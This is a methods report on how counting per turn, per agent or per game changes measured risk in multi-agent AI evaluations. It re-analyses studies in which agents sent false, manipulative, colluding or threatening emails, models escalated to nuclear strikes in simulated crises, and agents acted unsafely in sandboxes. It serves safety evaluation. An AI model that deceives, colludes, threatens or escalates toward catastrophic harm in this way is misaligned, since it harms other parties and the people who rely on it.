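# How the unit of counting changes measured risk in multi-agent AI evaluations

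## Turns, agents and games: the rates and how they are related

A multi-agent evaluation is a test in which several AI agents act in a shared environment while researchers record what each one does. An agent is a language model plus the software that lets it act, for example by sending a message, placing an order or launching a strike in a simulated war. Researchers run these tests because some failures, such as price fixing, need more than one party. The result is usually a percentage, such as a rate of lying or rule-breaking, and it depends on what the researchers chose to count. The same record can yield 5% under one count and 95% under another.

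Suppose four agents each run a delivery firm and compete for the same contracts. In each of ten rounds, every agent sends the customer one message, and a judge marks it as honest or false. The game produces 40 messages, one of which is a lie. A researcher could correctly report that 2.5% of messages were false, that 25% of agents lied, or that 100% of games contained a lie, since only one game was played.

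The unit of analysis is what a researcher counts once when computing a rate. A game is one complete run of an interaction. A turn is one action by one agent. An agent slot is one agent's place in one game. The word "slot" distinguishes the place from the model, because a single model often fills several places. For example, four copies of one model playing against each other occupy four slots.

### Four rates from one record

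Let $X_{git} = 1$ if agent $i$ in game $g$ fails at turn $t$, and $0$ otherwise. The definitions below assume the evaluator has already decided what counts as a failure, such as a lie, a strike or a broken rule. There are $G$ games. Game $g$ has $n_g$ agent slots, and the agent in slot $i$ has $T_{gi}$ turns.

The per-turn rate is the share of all single actions that are failures:

$$\text{per-turn rate} = \frac{\sum_{g,i,t} X_{git}}{\sum_{g,i} T_{gi}}$$

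For the per-agent rate, the researcher first reduces each slot to one number, $Y_{gi} = \max_t X_{git}$. The maximum of a row of zeros and ones is 1 as soon as the row holds a single 1, so $Y_{gi}$ marks an agent that failed at least once. The per-agent rate is the share of slots so marked:

$$\text{per-agent rate} = \frac{\sum_{g,i} Y_{gi}}{\sum_g n_g}$$

The remaining two rates reduce each game to one number. The any-agent rate is the share of games in which at least one agent failed at least once, and the all-agents rate is the share in which every agent did:

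$$\text{any-agent rate} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_g \max_i Y_{gi} \qquad \text{all-agents rate} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_g \min_i Y_{gi}$$

If the delivery firms play 100 games, they send 100 × 4 × 10 = 4,000 messages. If 40 of those are false, the per-turn rate is 1%, but calculating the other rates requires knowing which agents told the 40 lies and in which games.

| Where the 40 bad actions fall | Per-turn | Per-agent | Any-agent | All-agents |
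|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in each of 40 games | 1% | 10% | 40% | 0% |
| One by every agent in each of 10 games | 1% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Ten by a single agent in each of 4 games | 1% | 1% | 4% | 0% |
| All 40 in one game | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The top row describes agents that lie rarely, with the lies scattered across games. The bottom row describes 99 games without lies and one in which all four agents lied at every turn. Both rows have lies in 1% of messages, so a reader given only that rate cannot tell them apart. Someone who sees only "40% of games" may imagine something much worse than one lie per affected game.

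When all games have the same number of agents and turns, the per-turn rate never exceeds the per-agent rate, and the per-agent rate never exceeds the any-agent rate. This order can fail when the counts are unequal. For example, if one agent sends 100 messages and lies in all of them, while nine others send one truthful message each, the per-turn rate is 92% and the per-agent rate is 10%.

Some failures fall outside all four definitions. If several agents fish the same lake and each takes slightly too much, the lake may empty even though no single catch looks like a failure. No $X_{git}$ then records the loss. In such cases, researchers score the joint outcome, which is the result of the agents' combined choices, once per game.

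In real data, the rates differ by unit of counting in the same way as in the invented case. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated market in which typically four agents each run a vending-machine business for one simulated year. They classified 2,583 emails between the agents, and called an email misaligned if it contained a false factual claim, manipulation, collusion or a threat. By that standard, 12.6% of emails were misaligned, agents in 74.7% of agent slots (59 of 79) sent at least one misaligned email, and all 20 games included at least one. The 12.6% figure is a per-turn rate that covers only emails, not the agents' pricing and purchasing.

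Of all emails, 12.6% were misaligned, while 74.7% of agent slots contained at least one misaligned email. This gap is smaller than chance alone would produce. We calculate that an agent slot held about 33 emails on average. If every slot had held 33, and each email had independently carried a 12.6% risk, about 99% of slots would have contained a misaligned one. Either the misaligned emails were concentrated in some slots, or some agents wrote far fewer emails than others, but we cannot tell which from the published totals. Concentration is at least likely, since Li and colleagues note that baseline rates differ widely between the models that sent the emails.

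### From the agents' rates to the game's

A published table often gives a rate for each agent and no any-agent rate, or the reverse. The one limits the other, though not tightly. Number the delivery firms 1 to 4, and let $p_i$ be the share of games in which firm $i$ lies at least once. Then

$$\max_i p_i \;\le\; \text{any-agent rate} \;\le\; \min\Big(1, \sum_i p_i\Big)$$

The lower limit holds because every game in which firm 1 lies is a game with a lie in it. The upper limit, known as Boole's inequality or the union bound, holds because adding up the four rates counts every game with a lie at least once, and counts it twice if two firms lied. Suppose each firm lies in 10 of the 100 games. The any-agent rate is then between 10% and 40%. It is 10% if the firms all lie in the same 10 games and 40% if no two of them lie in the same game, and the table above includes both cases.

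The all-agents rate has similar limits. It is at most the smallest $p_i$ and at least $\sum_i p_i - (n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of agents. The lower limit is negative when failures are rare, so it is useful only when they are common. For example, if each of four agents fails in 90% of games, all four fail together in at least 60%.

To get a single number inside the limits one has to assume something about how failures coincide. The simplest assumption is independence, meaning that one agent's failure tells nothing about another's. If each of $n$ agents fails with probability $p$, each stays clean with probability $1-p$, all of them stay clean with probability $(1-p)^n$, and so

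$$\text{any-agent rate} = 1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ = 5%, the any-agent rate is 23% for five agents, 64% for twenty and 99.4% for a hundred, even though each agent is equally reliable in all three settings. The formula also works for turns, so the same record can produce both a 5% and a 95% failure rate. If each action has a 5% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 59 independent actions is 95%, and four agents reach their 59th combined action in the fifteenth round.

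Statisticians use this formula in multiple testing to calculate the chance of at least one false alarm across many significance tests. *When Null Hypothesis Significance Testing Is Unsuitable for Research* gives the chance at the usual 5% level as 22.62% for five independent tests and 40.13% for ten. *Beyond the one-way ANOVA for ’omics data*, also on multiple testing, distinguishes that chance from the expected number of false alarms. The same distinction applies to agents. The expected number of failing agents in a game of fixed size is $n$ times the per-agent rate regardless of how the failures coincide, whereas the any-agent rate depends on how they coincide.

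Evaluations of single agents use the same "any" and "all" measures under other names. *Think Before You Act* (2026), a paper on a checking step for agents, ran its main tests three times per task. It reports pass@3, the share of tasks that the agent solved in at least one run, and pass^3, the share solved in all three. Because these measure success, "any" is the more lenient standard. It becomes the stricter one when counting failures, where the share of tasks with at least one failed run is 100% minus pass^3. *EpiBench* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks that run over several turns, counts an episode as correct only if the agent answers every turn correctly, and also reports accuracy per turn. If an agent had a 90% chance of answering each of five turns correctly, and the turns were independent, it would get 59% of episodes right.

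Independence rarely holds inside a game. Within-game correlation is the degree to which failures in the same game occur together more often than chance would produce. For two agents that each fail with probability $p$, with correlation $\rho$ between their failures, the formula becomes

$$\text{any-agent rate} = 2p - p^2 - \rho\,p(1-p)$$

At $p$ = 10%, this gives 19% when $\rho$ is 0, 14.5% when $\rho$ is 0.5, and 10% when $\rho$ is 1. The per-agent rate is the same in all three cases, but as $\rho$ rises, the failures occur in fewer games and the all-agents rate rises from 1% to 10%.

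Agents need not influence each other for this to happen. Suppose half of the games use a scenario in which every agent has a 20% chance of failing, and the other half use one in which no agent fails. The four agents in each game act independently. The per-agent rate is 10%, so the formula for independent agents would predict an any-agent rate of 34%, but the true rate is 30% because no agent can fail in half of the games. Similarly, four copies of one model reading the same prompt are likely to have a similar tendency to fail.

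Influence between agents adds to the effect. In the vending market, Li and colleagues found that the odds of a misaligned reply were 1.65 times as high when the agent had received a misaligned email, and the odds of a misaligned email were 1.58 times as high when stock was low. A factor of 1.65 on the odds would raise a 10% risk to about 15.5% (own arithmetic). These are associations in observed data and do not prove that one email caused the next. Because outcomes within a game are correlated, rates are also less certain than the number of turns or agents suggests, and ten failures in one game are weaker evidence than ten failures spread across ten games.

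Agents' failures can also be negatively correlated. If a game stops at the first failure, no two agents can fail in the same game, so the any-agent rate equals its upper limit, the sum of the agents' rates.

When individual agents fail often, the any-agent rate adds little information to the per-agent rate. If four agents each failed independently at the vending market's rate of 74.7%, at least one would fail in 99.6% of games, so failures in 20 games out of 20 are what the per-agent rate would lead us to expect. A developer who halved the per-agent rate would reduce the any-agent rate only to 85% (own arithmetic).

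### Games of unequal size

So far every game has had the same number of agents and turns. In practice, agents go bankrupt, games end early, and a benchmark may mix small groups with large ones. Even an evaluator who has decided to count agents then has to choose whether each agent or each game gets equal weight in the average.

Suppose an evaluation has ten games with 2 agents and ten with 20, and exactly one agent fails in every game. Failures occur in 20 of the 220 agent slots, so the per-agent rate is 9%. The share of agents that fail is 50% in each small game and 5% in each large one, which averages 27.5% over the twenty games. The any-agent rate is 100% because every game has a failure.

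Game length has the same effect on turns, and game designers may not notice it. Suppose 50 games stop after two actions because the second was a failure, and another 50 run for twenty actions without one. Pooling all 1,100 actions gives a per-turn rate of 4.5%, while computing the rate inside each game and averaging gives 25%. The pooled rate is lower because the games with failures end early and contribute few actions.

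Medical statisticians have worked on this problem for cluster-randomised trials, which assign treatments to whole groups of people, such as hospitals or schools. They call the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate the estimand, to distinguish it from the method of calculation (the estimator) and the resulting number (the estimate). In *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials*, Kahan, Li and colleagues (2022) distinguish two estimands that trial reports tend to conflate. The participant-average effect weights every person equally and describes what the treatment does for the average patient, while the cluster-average effect weights every hospital equally and describes what it does in the average hospital.

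They illustrate the difference with a fictional trial of six clusters. Three small clusters have 10 people each and a treatment effect of 5; three large ones have 100 people each and an effect of 1. The participant-average effect, which weights each person equally, is 1.4, and the cluster-average effect, which weights each cluster equally, is 3. Both are calculated from the true effects, without sampling error, so more data would not bring them together.

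The two averages differ only under what this literature calls informative cluster size, where outcomes or effects vary with the number of people in the cluster. If large and small hospitals do equally well, the choice of weights doesn't matter. When the averages measure a difference between two treatments, they differ only if the treatment effect varies with cluster size. The choice of weights more easily affects a plain failure rate, which is what most evaluations of agents report. The averages will differ if failures are more common in small games than in large ones, or in short games than in long ones.

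How much this matters varies between real trials. Kahan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials*, re-analysed a trial of blood transfusion in six hospitals. The two averages differed by more than 10% for 5 of 17 outcomes and were close for most. Kahan, Blette and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials*, re-analysed a trial of sedation in 2,449 critically ill children, whose 31 clusters ranged from 12 to 272 children. One outcome was a breathing complication after removal of the ventilator tube. With every child weighted equally, the odds of this complication were 1.65 times as high under the new protocol as under usual care (p = 0.04). With every cluster weighted equally, they were 1.38 times as high (p = 0.17). At the conventional threshold of 0.05, the weighting therefore determines whether a reader would conclude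 that the protocol raised the risk. The trial is weaker evidence that cluster size truly mattered, because the difference between large and small clusters could itself be due to chance (p = 0.21).

A linear mixed-effects model, a common choice for grouped data, can produce a third rate. It weights each cluster, here a game, by $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$, where $n$ is the cluster's size and $\rho$ is the correlation within clusters. This weights agents equally when $\rho$ is 0 and games equally when $\rho$ is 1. Any value in between gives a rate that describes neither the average agent nor the average game, and that changes with the correlation. For the twenty games above, a $\rho$ of 0.1 gives about 14%, compared with the 9% and the 27.5%.

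Reports of cluster randomised trials seldom specify whether a result is an average over people or over clusters. In *Use of estimands in cluster randomised trials*, Bi, Copas and Kahan (2026) reviewed 73 published trials and found none that described its estimand. In 46 of them (63%), the reviewers could not work out from the methods which of the two averages was estimated. Evaluation of AI agents is a much newer practice and has no comparable reporting convention.

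### Runs outside the denominator

A rate also depends on which runs its denominator includes. A conditional denominator includes only the runs that meet some condition, such as having reached the point where a failure was possible.

*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 356 tasks in a sandbox with a working browser, file system and chat tool. In some tasks, simulated colleagues tried to talk the agent into something harmful. In 35% to 49% of tasks, depending on the model, the agent got stuck before it met the unsafe element, for instance because it could not log in or download a file. The researchers excluded those tasks. A language model acting as judge found unsafe behaviour in 49% of the remaining tasks for the best model and 73% for the worst.

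Multiplying each rate in their table by the share of tasks in which the agent reached the risky point gives the rate over all tasks. The range then falls to between 30% and 41%, and the order of the models changes. GPT-5 had an unsafe rate of 53%, against 63% for DeepSeek-R1. But GPT-5 reached the risky point in 65% of tasks and DeepSeek-R1 in only 51%, so over all tasks GPT-5 behaved unsafely in 34% and DeepSeek-R1 in 32%. A two-point difference is too small to rank DeepSeek-R1 as safer, but GPT-5's original ten-point advantage depends on leaving out the tasks in which DeepSeek-R1 was not capable enough to reach the risky point.

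The conditional rate is weak for comparing models because each model's denominator depends on its own behavior. If the weaker agent doesn't reach the risky point in the harder tasks, the two rates describe different sets of tasks. Clinical trials have a similar problem when patients stop treatment or change hospitals partway through. *CRT-Estimands Framework* (Kahan, Bretz and colleagues, 2026), a consensus guideline, lists five ways to deal with such events. One restricts the comparison to people who would have stayed in under either treatment, or to those who would have left under either. For two models, the nearest equivalent is the set of tasks on which both reached the risky point. Computing rates on that set requires records for each task, not just averages for each model.

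Violation rates also depend on whether turns without action are counted. If an agent does nothing in half of its turns, its violation rate per turn is half its rate per action. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026), a benchmark of agents in simulated economies, classifies every decision as compliant action, violation or no action. It reports the share of no action separately, on the ground that abstaining is not the same as being safe.

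Unclear cases can also bias a rate. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) counts a run as unsafe if at least one executed action breaks a rule, and excludes a run with unresolved judgments from the denominator unless a violation has already been identified in it. A partly unresolved run can therefore count as unsafe but never as safe. Suppose that 100 runs include 20 with a violation, 60 clean ones and 20 unresolved ones without a known violation. The published rate would be 20 out of 80, or 25%, while the true rate could be anything from 20% to 40%. This can happen at more points in a game with several agents, because one unreadable message may remove a turn, an agent slot or the whole game from the count.

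## Simulated nuclear crises: 95% of games, or a few percent of actions

In early 2026, several news reports described AI models as quick to start nuclear wars. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported nuclear use in 95% of 21 simulated war games. The figure comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers and recorded how far each side escalated. The paper's tables are detailed enough to recompute the rate exactly per agent slot and approximately per action.

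### How the simulation works

OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two, and one game against a copy of itself. The 21 games ran for 329 turns in total and had 42 agent slots, 14 for each model. In every turn, both sides moved at the same time. Each model assessed the crisis, predicted the opponent's next action, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

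The models chose from 30 actions arranged as an escalation ladder, an idea Payne took from the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. Each step has a number, which the models did not see. Eight steps with negative numbers are concessions, and 0 means returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions. Steps numbered 3 to 100 apply diplomatic, economic and conventional military pressure. At 125 a state announces that it is considering nuclear weapons. At 450 it carries out a tactical (limited) nuclear strike on a military target. At 850 it threatens to destroy major cities, and at 1000 it attacks the enemy's capital and population centres.

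The side that chose the higher step in a turn gained territory, roughly in proportion to the gap between the two steps, and won outright once its lead reached 5 points. No model made a concession in any of the 21 games.

Payne also built accidents into the simulation. Whenever a model chose a step of 125 or more, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with a step one to three places higher. The simulation told the affected model about the accident but showed its opponent only the higher action.

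### Two results of 95%

Payne's paper uses the figure of 95% for two different results. In the overview of the results, it refers to mutual nuclear signalling. Both sides reached step 125 in 95% of games, and at least one side did in every game. In a later passage on the nuclear taboo, it refers to tactical use. At least one side reached step 450 in 95% of games, and at least one side reached step 850 in 76%. The paper's other tables support both 95% figures.

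Payne reports that Claude and Gemini reached step 125, the threshold for signalling, in 100% of their slots and GPT-5.2 in 93%. That is 14, 14 and 13 slots, or 41 of 42. Only one slot had no signalling, so both sides signalled in 20 of 21 games, or 95%.

For tactical use, the per-model figures are 86% for Claude, 79% for Gemini and 64% for GPT-5.2, or 12, 11 and 9 slots. These 32 slots could be spread over 16 to 21 games, but in the game between two copies of GPT-5.2, neither side went above step 125 in 40 turns, so the maximum is 20. The published 95% is therefore the highest value that the other tables allow, and it means that every game except the one between the two copies of GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold. HotHardware's *AI Used Nukes With Terrifying Frequency In Tactical War Games Study* also reports 20 out of 21 games.

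The 95% for signalling is an all-agents rate, while the 95% for tactical use is an any-agent rate. Secondary accounts often confuse the two. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) understates the signalling in its headline, since signalling occurred in all 21 games. The release's body correctly applies the 95% to mutual signalling, and then quotes Payne using it for tactical strikes. Some reports say "95% of scenarios", but the tournament had only seven scenarios, and 95% of seven is not a whole number.

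Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gave different figures, with tactical weapons in about 75% of games and strategic threats in about half. These are close to the per-agent rates of 76% and 43%, which are the averages of Payne's figures for the three models. If the article used those averages, its percentages are fine, but they are rates per agent rather than per game.

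The label "tactical use" is also inaccurate, because Payne counts every action at step 450 or above, including steps 850 and 950, which are threats. A model that went straight from conventional fighting to threatening cities would therefore count as having used a nuclear weapon. Payne notes three occasions when a side made a strategic threat before any tactical strike. If these occurred in three separate games, and neither side used a nuclear weapon later in any of them, actual nuclear use occurred in 17 of 21 games, or 81% (own arithmetic).

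### From games to slots to single actions

Agents reached step 450 or higher in 32 of 42 slots, a per-agent rate of 76%. At least one side reached this threshold in 20 games. If both sides reached it in $b$ games and only one side did in $a$ games, then $a + b = 20$ and $a + 2b = 32$, so $b = 12$ and $a = 8$. Both sides therefore reached it in 12 of the 21 games (57%). Of the ten slots that stayed below the threshold, two were in GPT-5.2's game against itself. The other eight were one from each one-sided game, and GPT-5.2 held three of them, Gemini three and Claude two.

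Strategic threats are much less common per agent than per game. Payne's rates of 64%, 29% and 36% for the three models amount to 18 of 42 agent slots, or 43%, but those 18 were spread over 16 games, or 76% of the total. Only two games had threats from both sides. The per-agent rate of tactical use also happens to be 76%, so the two figures are easy to confuse.

The number of single actions at or above step 450 is harder to establish. Payne lists 28 in an analysis of whether nuclear strikes made opponents back down: 12 by Claude, 9 by Gemini and 7 by GPT-5.2. That analysis omits actions in the last turn of a game, because the opponent could not respond to them. The total is at least 32, because 32 slots reached the threshold at least once, and at most 60, because each of those slots could add only one last-turn action to the 28. The models took about 650 actions in all, so the per-turn rate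 is between 5% and 9%.

The same reasoning applies to the other thresholds. In the table below, the per-game figures for the first three thresholds come from Payne, except the 57% and 10%. The other figures are this report's own calculations, and the last row assumes the three full-scale attacks happened in three different games.

| Step reached | Single actions | Agent slots | Games, at least one side | Games, both sides |
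|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125+) | 41–48% | 98% | 100% | 95% |
| Tactical use (450+) | 5–9% | 76% | 95% | 57% |
| Strategic threat (850+) | 3–7% | 43% | 76% | 10% |
| Strategic war (1000) | 0.5% | 7% | 14% | 0% |

The ranges for single actions assume that Payne counted threshold crossings the same way throughout, which is not certain. For example, Payne writes in one place that opponents de-escalated after 14% of tactical-level actions, and in another that they did so after 18%. Calculating an exact rate would require the turn-by-turn records, which Payne has put online with the code.

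For tactical use, the rates per slot and per game are almost exactly what they would be if the two sides acted independently. If each side had an independent 76% chance of crossing the threshold, at least one would cross it in 94% of games and both in 58%. The actual figures are 95% and 57%. For strategic threats, independence would give at least one in 67% of games and both in 18%, but the actual figures are 76% and 10%. This gap suggests that the two sides' threats are negatively correlated, perhaps because a side that threatened cities often won before the other could do so. With 21 games, the gap could also be due to chance.

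### Quiet games are long

The per-turn rate is low partly because restraint prolongs a game and escalation shortens it. A model that jumped far above its opponent on the ladder took a lot of territory at once. In the game between two copies of Claude, one side was almost 4 points behind after five turns. In turn 7 it issued a strategic threat while the other side chose a much lower step, and it won immediately. GPT-5.2's game against itself lasted 40 turns and included no tactical strikes. It was only one of 21 games, but it supplied 80 actions, 12% of the tournament's total. Leaving it out would raise the per-turn rate for tactical use from 5–9% to about 6–11%.

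In another 40-turn game, between Claude and GPT-5.2, Claude announced a minor nuclear deployment in the final turn but instead threatened the enemy's cities. If that was the only action above the threshold, the per-turn rate for the game is 1 in 80, or 1.25%. A game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini ended in turn 5 with a full-scale attack, so at least 1 of its 10 actions was above the threshold. The any-agent rate counts each game once because both went nuclear, but a per-turn rate would make the first look at least eight times as safe.

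Game length also changes how much each model contributes to the total. GPT-5.2 filled a third of the slots but took about 280 of the 650 actions, or 43%, because its games tended to run long. Pooling all actions therefore gives the most weight to the most restrained model. Between 3% and 6% of GPT-5.2's actions were at or above step 450, compared with 6% to 13% for Claude and 6% to 11% for Gemini (own arithmetic).

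Adding uneventful turns at the start of each game could lower these percentages without making any model safer. The rate per game would stay the same, or rise if the extra turns led to strikes in games that would otherwise have had none.

### Deadlines and unequal mixes

Nine of the games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns but no deadline in the story. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at that point won. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical threshold in 1 of 6 open-ended slots (17%) and in all 8 deadline slots. In the last turn of one deadline game, a race for mineral deposits, it reasoned that it was behind and had no later turn to recover in, chose a tactical strike, and won.

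GPT-5.2's overall rate of 64% averages its 17% in open-ended games and 100% in games with deadlines, so it depends on how many of each the model played. The mix differed between models. Claude had 8 open-ended slots and 6 with deadlines, GPT-5.2 had 6 and 8, and Gemini had 4 and 10. With the same two rates but Gemini's mix, GPT-5.2's overall rate would have been 76%, close to Gemini's 79%. With Claude's mix, it would have been 52% (own arithmetic). Most of the apparent difference between GPT-5.2 and Gemini could therefore come from the schedule.

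The any-agent rate almost completely hides the effect of deadlines. It is 8 of 9 for open-ended games and 12 of 12 for games with deadlines, because only one game, which was open-ended, had no tactical-level action. GPT-5.2's restraint in open-ended games barely affects the rate, because when it took no tactical-level action against Claude or Gemini, the opponent did.

The deadlines themselves may not have caused the change. Payne acknowledges that their effect can't be fully separated from that of the scenarios they came with. One deadline scenario tells both leaders that the enemy is about to launch a nuclear attack, while the open-ended ones concern alliances and the rise and decline of great powers. The opponents also differed. GPT-5.2 played five deadline games against Gemini and three against Claude. Its open-ended games were three against Claude, one against Gemini and one against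 itself, which counts twice because GPT-5.2 played both sides. A cleaner test would run the same scenario and pairings with and without a deadline.

### Chosen actions and accidents

Accidents occurred 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games. The models took between about 268 and 309 actions at nuclear level, so the simulation raised roughly one in six of them to a higher step (own arithmetic). An accident can carry a model across the tactical threshold, because a strike is three steps above step 175, at which a state moves tactical weapons forward. Payne's rates include the effects of accidents, and Payne does not state how many of the 32 slots crossed the threshold only because of one.

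For full-scale nuclear war, the paper does separate deliberate from accidental escalation. Three slots reached step 1000, but only Gemini chose it, in a scenario about an imminent enemy first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, once after choosing step 950, a final warning, and once after choosing step 725, several tactical strikes that it described as strictly limited to military targets. GPT-5.2 therefore has the highest rate of strategic war by outcome, at 14% of its slots, even though it never chose it. Live Science incorrectly reported that no model had voluntarily escalated to all-out war, although Gemini had.

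The accident from 725 also affects the rate of strategic threats. GPT-5.2 had not chosen to go as high as step 850 in that game, so it reached that step by choice in at most 4 of 14 slots (29%), instead of the published 5 (36%).

*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the design because accidents could only raise an action, and because a chart of the models' behaviour includes the raised actions without marking them. The post also objects to Payne's contrast between GPT-5.2's willingness to reach step 1000 and Claude's apparent refusal to go beyond 850. That objection is sound, because Claude's clean record is partly due to luck. Claude chose step 850 ten times, and an accident of two or three steps from there leads to full-scale war. If jumps of one, two and three steps are equally likely, the chance of at least one such accident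 in ten choices is 29% to 65% (own arithmetic). The "twice as likely" claim in the post's title is much weaker, since it rests on two accidents and one choice.

The actions a model chooses are better evidence of its tendencies than a count that includes accidents. An evaluator who wants to know how a crisis between automated systems might end should include accidents, but the result then depends on the accident probability, which Payne set.

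Deleting the 46 raised actions from the record would not remove their influence. The opponent took each one for a deliberate escalation, and no model ever explained that its action had been unintended. The opponent's next choice was therefore a response to something the first model had not decided to do. Measuring what the models do on their own would require a tournament without accidents, and only three of the 21 games come close to that.

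### One strike as a catastrophe

The any-agent rate is well justified here because no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and the next use would be a disaster regardless of which side fired. A government deciding whether to let such systems manage a crisis would want to know how often the crisis stays non-nuclear. In this tournament, that happened in one game out of 21, though with so few games, the 95% confidence interval for nuclear use runs from about 76% to almost 100%.

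A rate per action can make the danger look small. The average game contained about 31 actions. If each action had an independent 5% chance of being a tactical strike, a 31-action game would have an 80% chance of at least one, and at 9% per action the chance would be 95%. A reader who learns only that most actions stayed below the threshold might conclude that the models were cautious. The LessWrong post comes close to this conclusion when it responds to the 95% headline by noting that no model was at or above the tactical threshold in more than 11% of its actions. Both figures are accurate, and the rate per action does not rebut the rate per game.

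The 95% figure is misleading, however, as a description of a model. The news site Common Dreams wrote that the three models "decided to deploy nuclear weapons in 95% of the scenarios", but no model did so at that rate. Twelve of GPT-5.2's 13 games (92%) went nuclear, but in three of those only its opponent crossed the threshold. Judging GPT-5.2 by the outcome of its games would blame it for what Claude and Gemini did. Its own rate was 64%, and 17% in open-ended games.

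The 95% also cannot be compared with a rate from a test in which one model makes one decision, because any-agent rates rise with the number of agents and turns.

### The rules of the game

Several critics argue that the simulation pushed the models towards nuclear use. If so, even a correctly counted rate would partly measure the simulation's design. In the podcast episode *Do AIs Use Nukes 95% of the Time?*, the historian Joseph Campo points to the instructions. In the first-strike scenario, leaders are told that hesitation means total annihilation and that success requires decisive nuclear action. In another, they are told that defeat would bring the end of the regime and their own imprisonment or execution. Campo considers these stakes far higher than those of the Cuban Missile Crisis, and concludes that the 95% figure reflects the scenarios much more than the models.

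The scoring also favored escalation. The player on the higher step gained territory, so a player who stayed low while the opponent climbed would lose. Another rule gave strategic threats their full effect only after someone had crossed the tactical threshold. Until then, a threat against cities moved no more territory than a much milder one. Firing a tactical weapon could therefore make a player's later threats more valuable.

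League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, report a small experiment that supports this criticism. The two analysts, from the US nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, had AI players act out a border dispute between two nuclear powers. When the players set their own goals, they found ways to avoid war, even after the researchers gave one side new tactical weapons. After the researchers explicitly told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, nuclear strikes followed. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so the experiment cannot show which difference from Payne's design mattered.

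Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, offer a different explanation. They note that published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on backing down, so models trained on it would be expected to escalate. They accept such games as evidence about language models but not about how human leaders would behave.

Payne's data show that the scenario cannot be the whole explanation. In the scenario about a threatened alliance, Claude and Gemini reached step 850 within 16 turns, GPT-5.2 and Claude reached 575 within 19, and two copies of GPT-5.2 stayed at or below 125 for 40 turns. The instructions and scoring were the same in all three games, so the models must account for some of the difference, unless it was due to chance, which is possible with only one game per pairing. GPT-5.2 also behaved differently in open-ended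 games than in games with a deadline, which is evidence that the design influences behaviour. To separate the effects of model and design, League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs of a single scenario with a single model, varying only whether the players receive a goal and whether they choose from a menu.

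## Two-player dilemmas: scoring the joint outcome or each agent's choice

In Payne's crisis games, one side could cause the catastrophe alone, but in many other two-agent encounters, the harm depends on the combination of the agents' choices. An evaluator can score that combination once per game or score each agent's choice separately.

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models on 1,535 short scenarios about AI-related dangers, such as an arms race in autonomous weapons or a rushed product launch. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 write the scenarios from suitable entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of published AI risks. Each scenario has two players with two options each, and follows one of six patterns from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The last column below gives the share of games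 in which the two players reached the highest possible total payoff, averaged over the 15 models.

| Game | Scenarios | The players' problem | Best joint outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 490 | Each gains by defecting, but both lose if both defect | 47% |
| Chicken | 379 | Standing firm pays if the other yields; if neither yields, both face disaster | 77% |
| Stag Hunt | 317 | The best result needs both to take a risk | 57% |
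| Coordination | 180 | Both want to match, and any match is equally good | 80% |
| Battle of the Sexes | 141 | Both want to match, but they prefer different options | 47% |
| No Conflict | 28 | One option is best for both, whatever the other does | 100% |

In a standard version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so two players who follow their own interest get 1 point each instead of 3. In one of the benchmark's scenarios, a defence minister must either accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival faces the same decision. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits.

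Each player makes one decision per game. The researchers show the same model the story from each player's side and record its choices. This is self-play, in which copies of one model fill both agent slots. The copies do not exchange messages or see each other's choices.

### What the 39% counts

Cobben and colleagues write in the abstract that agents "fail to choose socially beneficial actions in 39%" of high-stakes cases. Read literally, that is a rate per choice. The caption of their main results table supports this reading, because it describes the score as a "fraction of actions". The definition of the score in the methods is different:

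$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \mathbb{1}\big[W(s_i) = W(s_i^*)\big]$$

Here $s_i$ is the pair of choices in scenario $i$, $W(s_i)$ is the sum of the two players' payoffs, and $s_i^*$ is the pair with the highest sum. The bracket equals 1 if the players reached that highest sum and 0 if they did not. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a single defection makes it 0. The 39% is therefore the share of games that missed the best joint outcome. In the caption of a companion table that uses another measure of welfare, Cobben and colleagues describe the score as a fraction of "joint choices", which fits the formula.

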